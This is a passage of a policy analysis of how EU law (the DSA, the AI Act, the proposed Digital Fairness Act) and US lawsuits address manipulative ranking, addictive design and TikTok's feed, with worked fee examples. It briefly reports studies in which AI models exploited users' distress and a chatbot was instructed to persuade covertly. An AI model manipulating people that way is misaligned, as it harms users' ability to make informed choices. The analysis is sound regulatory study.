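Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. The EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from a Brussels think tank, grants that this argument has "surface appeal", because both the DSA and consumer law already prohibit misleading people. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that deceptive design is often illegal already, but points out that it has spread anyway. Authorities have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, and a blacklist would spare them that work for the most common tricks.

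The proposal would also count people in difficult personal circumstances as vulnerable consumers, a change that Sibony and colleagues welcome. But the circumstances would have to be grave enough to impair someone's judgment. A saver who is merely short of money this month might not qualify, even though most of the models Jiang and colleagues tested exploited customers' distress or lack of money.

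Only one of these bans, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, was written specifically for AI. It prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break this rule by distorting people's behaviour even if it did not aim to.

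The requirement of significant harm excludes many rankings. Fund B costs only $8 a year more than Fund A for someone with $1,000 invested, but $400 more for someone with $50,000. A chatbot instructed to persuade people without being noticed, like one that Salvi and colleagues tested, is a more obvious target than a list of funds. The AI Act has no special rules for recommender systems, and Fabbri discusses this as a possible missed opportunity.

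### Addictive features and the off switch

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal to protect children online, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of EU legislation. The Digital Fairness Act would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so consumer law could apply to a feed even if it doesn't sell its users anything.

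For the most part, companies would only have to let users turn such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves the work to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn the features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet in the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate and critics then used as an argument against privacy law.

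The evidence on defaults supports her objection. Suppose 90 per cent of users leave autoplay on when it starts on. If it started off instead, and the default had an average effect, the formula used earlier predicts that about 73 per cent would turn it on. An off switch alone would therefore leave 10 users in every 100 with autoplay off, and changing the default would add another 17. Default effects vary so widely that the real number could be very different, but a company could measure it by randomly giving new users one setting or the other.

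ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, rejects the category of addictive design. Its head of European tech policy says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a test of "excessive" use might also cover books and television. This is a reasonable objection to the word "addictive", but people can regret the time they spend on an app without having a disorder. Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes such use without assuming addiction, and a company can measure it by asking users after randomly chosen sessions whether they stayed longer than they meant to. In *Addictive online design* (2026), published on the same day as the proposal, the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, acknowledges gaps and points of debate in the evidence.

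None of the features listed above is a ranking. Switching off autoplay stops the top-ranked video from starting by itself but leaves it at the top. The four provisions compare as follows:

| Provision | Status | Who must comply | Does it reach the ranking itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | In force | Online platforms | Only if the order or its label deceives or manipulates |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Those who supply or use AI systems | Yes, but only where significant harm is likely |
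| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Any business with an online interface | Possibly, under the general ban; the blacklist is aimed at interface tricks |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | Businesses that use addictive features | Not through the features named so far |

The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after it became law. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, reports that an accompanying enforcement reform could bring fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's annual global turnover.

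Nobody yet knows how much the new bans would change people's choices. Even with full compliance, much of a ranking's influence would remain, because the savings app can move Fund A from the top of the list to the bottom without a fake notification or a hidden button.

### Duties to assess and reduce risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to the whole design of a service, including its recommender system. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so these duties also apply to an AI assistant. Article 34 does not mention addictive design, but the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) notes that recital 83, which guides the article's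 interpretation, refers to interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions".

The Commission applied these duties to TikTok's design in a preliminary finding on 6 February. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. It had also disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. In the Commission's preliminary view, users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders, and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the case concerns the platform's design and goes beyond illegal content.

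In November the Commission added a case about the ranking itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

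The investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as clips of what someone eats in a day. Officials argued that one such clip can look harmless but that hundreds or thousands in a row damage people's mental well-being. Removing videos would not solve this, because each one is acceptable on its own. The alleged harm comes from how the software selects videos, treating watching and liking as signs of interest, so the Commission's case is against ranking by engagement.

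TikTok already gives users ways to change their feeds, but the Commission thinks they do not work well enough. Martin reports that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over people's requests to see less of something.

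A simplified score shows how this could happen. Suppose a feed ranks videos by expected viewing time in seconds and subtracts 20 points if the user has marked the topic "not interested". Someone who finds it hard to look away from diet videos watches them for 45 seconds on average and everything else for 20. After the penalty, diet videos score 25 and everything else scores 20, so diet videos stay at the top. The "not interested" button would work only if the penalty were more than 25 points, and the penalty would have to be larger for users who find it harder to look away.

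The Commission therefore wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time may have a limited effect, because people who watch diet videos for a long time may also like and share them, and a system that still uses likes and shares could recommend many of the same videos. TikTok could measure the effect by running the new ranking for a random group of users.

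TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can inspect the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its global turnover.

Outsiders cannot yet judge the evidence, because the investigators are keeping their test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. That is plausible if the aim is to show that the feed repeats a subject, since test accounts can reveal this. But to show that the repetition harms people, they would need to compare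 similar users who did and did not experience it.

TikTok may have data of this kind. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which showed that TikTok had kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Regulators should ask TikTok for the results of comparing this group with its other users. Holdout groups are acceptable for testing whether a new ranking sells more funds, but a company that has good reason to believe a safeguard protects vulnerable people should give it to all of them. To learn what works best, it should compare different versions of the safeguard.

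A duty to assess risks does not guarantee that a company will reduce them. The Commission says TikTok identified some of these problems in its own assessments but did not analyse them properly or introduce adequate safeguards. The KIDS Act would be more specific and forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Because of the word "solely", a formula that gave 99 per cent of its weight to viewing time and 1 per cent to a survey answer might comply and produce almost the same feed as one based on viewing time alone.

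### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) adds that Article 27 requires platforms that offer several orderings to let people reach and change their choice directly.

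Article 38 removes personalisation, but the company can keep the same objective. If the savings app ranked its funds for all users by average expected fee, the order would be B, C, A, with the most expensive fund at the top. A social network could show everyone the posts with the most shares, and an AI assistant that knew nothing about the user could still recommend only Fund B.

On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make this choice easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to remember what people chose. According to Fabbri, the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the option was hard to find and that the apps returned to the profiled feed when people reopened them, and even when they moved between the home page, the comments and the short videos. Bits of Freedom had relied on Article 25, which bans interface tricks, as well as Articles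 27 and 38. Such a ban can therefore protect a choice between rankings even where it does not govern the rankings themselves.

Australia also wants to let people turn the algorithm off. Trattner cites earlier arguments that a simple on-off switch is not enough, and the savings app shows one reason. The table uses the earlier model of 1,000 visitors. It assumes that 5 per cent of them find and choose an alphabetical list when the fee ranking is the default, and that 25 per cent choose the fee ranking when the alphabetical list is the default.

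| What the company does | Sales of Fund A | Yearly fees |
|---|---|---|
| Shows everyone the fee ranking | 9 | $293 |
| Offers an alphabetical list as an option | 10 | $289 |
| Makes the alphabetical list the default and offers the ranking | 25 | $236 |
| Shows everyone the alphabetical list | 30 | $218 |

Offering the alphabetical list as an option lowers fees by about 1 per cent, while making it the default lowers them by 19 per cent. The law could require the same two lists in both cases. The alphabetical list lowers fees here only because the cheapest fund comes first alphabetically.

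Take-up can be much higher than 5 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the active X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the chronological feed before it began. But people who look for such a setting tend to differ from those who don't, and may be the ones the ranking influenced least. Users who switch may also keep following accounts they started following under the ranking, as probably happened in that study.

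Low take-up of a plain feed can reflect a preference for the ranking as well as inertia. When Allcott and colleagues required Google users to choose a search engine, nearly all stayed with Google. A platform could run a similar test by randomly assigning users to have the ranking as their default, have the plain feed as their default, or be required to choose. If 5 per cent of those with the ranking as default and 30 per cent of those required to choose ended up with the plain feed, inertia would account for most of the difference. If both figures were near 5 per cent, most people would probably want the ranking, and a regulator would do better to change what the ranking maximises.

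### Labels and explanations

Article 27 also requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. EU consumer law bans businesses from hiding that a seller has paid for a higher place in search results. These rules try to help people take the order into account, without changing it.

The evidence that labelling works is mixed. Labels on individual search results greatly reduced the effect of biased rankings in Epstein and colleagues' experiments, but a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of Salvi and colleagues' chatbot. The studies differ in too many ways to show which kind of label is best. One difference is that a searcher can skip a labelled link, whereas a chatbot keeps promoting the labelled product.

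People saw these labels while choosing. Far fewer will see an account of the main parameters if it appears in a platform's terms and conditions, where it is more useful to auditors and journalists than to someone scrolling. For savers, the most useful disclosure is probably the fee in dollars a year, shown beside every fund. The company could test this by showing the fees to a random half of new visitors, then asking buyers in both groups to choose again with full information. If a smaller share of buyers switched funds in the group that had seen the fees, the disclosure would have helped.

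### Controls that users set themselves

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. According to Trattner, Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but the software combines these instructions with the signals it already has. Instagram and TikTok offer controls for particular topics, though TikTok says its controls do not remove a topic entirely.

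Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. If the software treats "no more of this" as one signal among many, later behaviour can outweigh it, as in the example of the diet videos. Trattner argues that such an instruction should have a defined effect. A topic paused for a month should stay paused for the whole month, even if the person reads one article about it. People should also be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their preferences, and the platform should explain what it will show instead.

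A full reset is less targeted. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which are voluntary, recommend complete and permanent resets. After a reset, Instagram starts personalising again from new behaviour, and reviewing the accounts one follows is optional. The X experiment suggests that this review may matter more than the reset. A platform could test this by resetting recommendations for two random groups of volunteers and asking only one group to review the accounts they follow.

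Studies of controls often recruit people and show them the controls, so an assessor can learn little from them about how many users would find the controls unprompted. Fabbri, for example, built a short-video platform on which users could set their topics and the diversity of recommendations with sliders, and decide how many videos each of two algorithms supplied. One of the user studies began with a walk-through explaining every feature. Such studies can show whether people understand and like a control, but an assessor also needs the company's records of how many ordinary users have ever used it.

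Trattner proposes checking over time whether a topic comes back and whether "show less" reduces its frequency compared with a suitable baseline. An outsider could do this with two sets of test accounts that have the same history, in which diet videos make up 20 per cent of the feed. One set asks for fewer of them:

| Diet videos in the feed | Accounts that asked for fewer | Other accounts | Effect of the request |
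|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Four weeks later | 14% | 18% | 4 points |

In this example, most of the effect disappears within a month. If only 3 per cent of users ever ask for fewer diet videos, the control lowers the share of diet videos in the average user's feed by about 0.1 percentage points. It may still help the people who use it, but the platform could not offer it as a safeguard for everyone. As Trattner notes, better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

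### Ranking by what users say they want

The Commission's demand that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences would change the ranking for everyone, including people who never change a setting. Milli and colleagues (2025) examined this idea in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by asking Twitter users to rate posts from their engagement-ranked feed and from a chronological one. The engagement ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

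Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts by users' stated preferences. The new feeds contained less angry, partisan and hostile material, but they may also have contained a larger share of posts that agreed with the user's own politics. The study is evidence of what such a ranking would show people, but it could not measure effects on their opinions, satisfaction or time online because nobody used the reordered feed over a period of weeks.

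The nearest evidence on those effects comes from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which rankings that did not simply maximise engagement slightly reduced hostility between parties and barely changed daily use. But the researchers chose those rankings for their social effects, and users reported slightly worse experiences overall. A ranking built on each person's own answers might satisfy users more but reduce hostility less.

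A platform cannot ask every user about every post, so it has to survey a sample, train a model to predict users' answers and rank by the predictions, which will sometimes be wrong. Operators can also add the answers to the ranking formula but give them too little weight to change the order. Suppose the savings app asks buyers to choose again after seeing all the fees, and 95 per cent of those who bought Fund A keep it, compared with 70 per cent for Fund B and 90 per cent for Fund C. If the company multiplies each fund's expected fee by these shares, the scores are 5.7 cents for A, 14 for B and 11.25 for C, and the order is still B, C, A. If it instead ranks by the chance that a user will buy a fund and keep it, the scores are 0.0285, 0.014 and 0.0225, which puts A first and B last. An assessor should therefore check whether survey answers have changed the order, as well as whether they appear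 in the formula.

A ranking can change users' stated preferences. A platform that uses these preferences should keep surveying a holdout group, and could add a penalty on preference shifts like the one Carroll and colleagues tested in simulation.

### Damages in American courts

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July, so the verdict is not yet a secure precedent.

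The woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields companies from liability for what other people post. The companies' lawyers repeatedly asked whether the evidence concerned material the law protects. A claim about ranking may be harder to separate from content, since a feed's harm usually depends on which posts it selects. The verdict therefore supports claims against autoplay more than claims against ranking by engagement.

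Six million dollars is a small sum for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and 1,000 awards of that size would total $6 billion. In another case, US states claim that Meta intentionally designed its platforms to be addictive and harmed children's mental health. Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* calls it a potential trillion-dollar trial.

Liability can lead a company to change harmful designs that regulators haven't thought of, but a verdict of this kind does not specify a safer feed. Liability may also discourage research, because managers have a reason not to run tests whose results could help to prove negligence. A legal duty to assess risks counters this by making it a breach not to assess them. To evaluate the effect of lawsuits, researchers would need to know which features the companies changed afterwards and whether harm fell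 among their users compared with users of similar services.

### Matching the remedy to the influence

| Remedy | Influence it can reduce | Measurement that would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative design | Pressure and deception from prompts, settings and misleading labels | Fewer people reverse their choice when they choose again on a neutral screen |
| Off switch for addictive features | Unplanned use by people who find the switch | Take-up, and fewer sessions that users say ran too long, counted across all users |
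| Addictive features off by default | Unplanned use by people who leave settings alone | The same survey, with new users randomly given either default |
| Duty to assess and reduce risk | Harmful repetition and other effects of the whole design | Shorter runs of videos on one subject, and better well-being than in a comparable group |
| Feed without profiling | Effects of personalisation, but not of the objective | Change among everyone offered the feed, including those who never switch |
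| Labels and explanations | Unwarranted trust in the order | Fewer people choose a promoted option that they would reject with full information |
| User controls | Unwanted topics and outdated inferences | The topic is still rarer after a month than in matching accounts that made no request |
| Ranking by stated preference | The gap between what holds attention and what people value | Over several months, users rate what they saw more highly and keep to their plans more often than under the engagement ranking |
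| Damages | Harm from careless design | Companies change the design, and harm falls compared with similar services |
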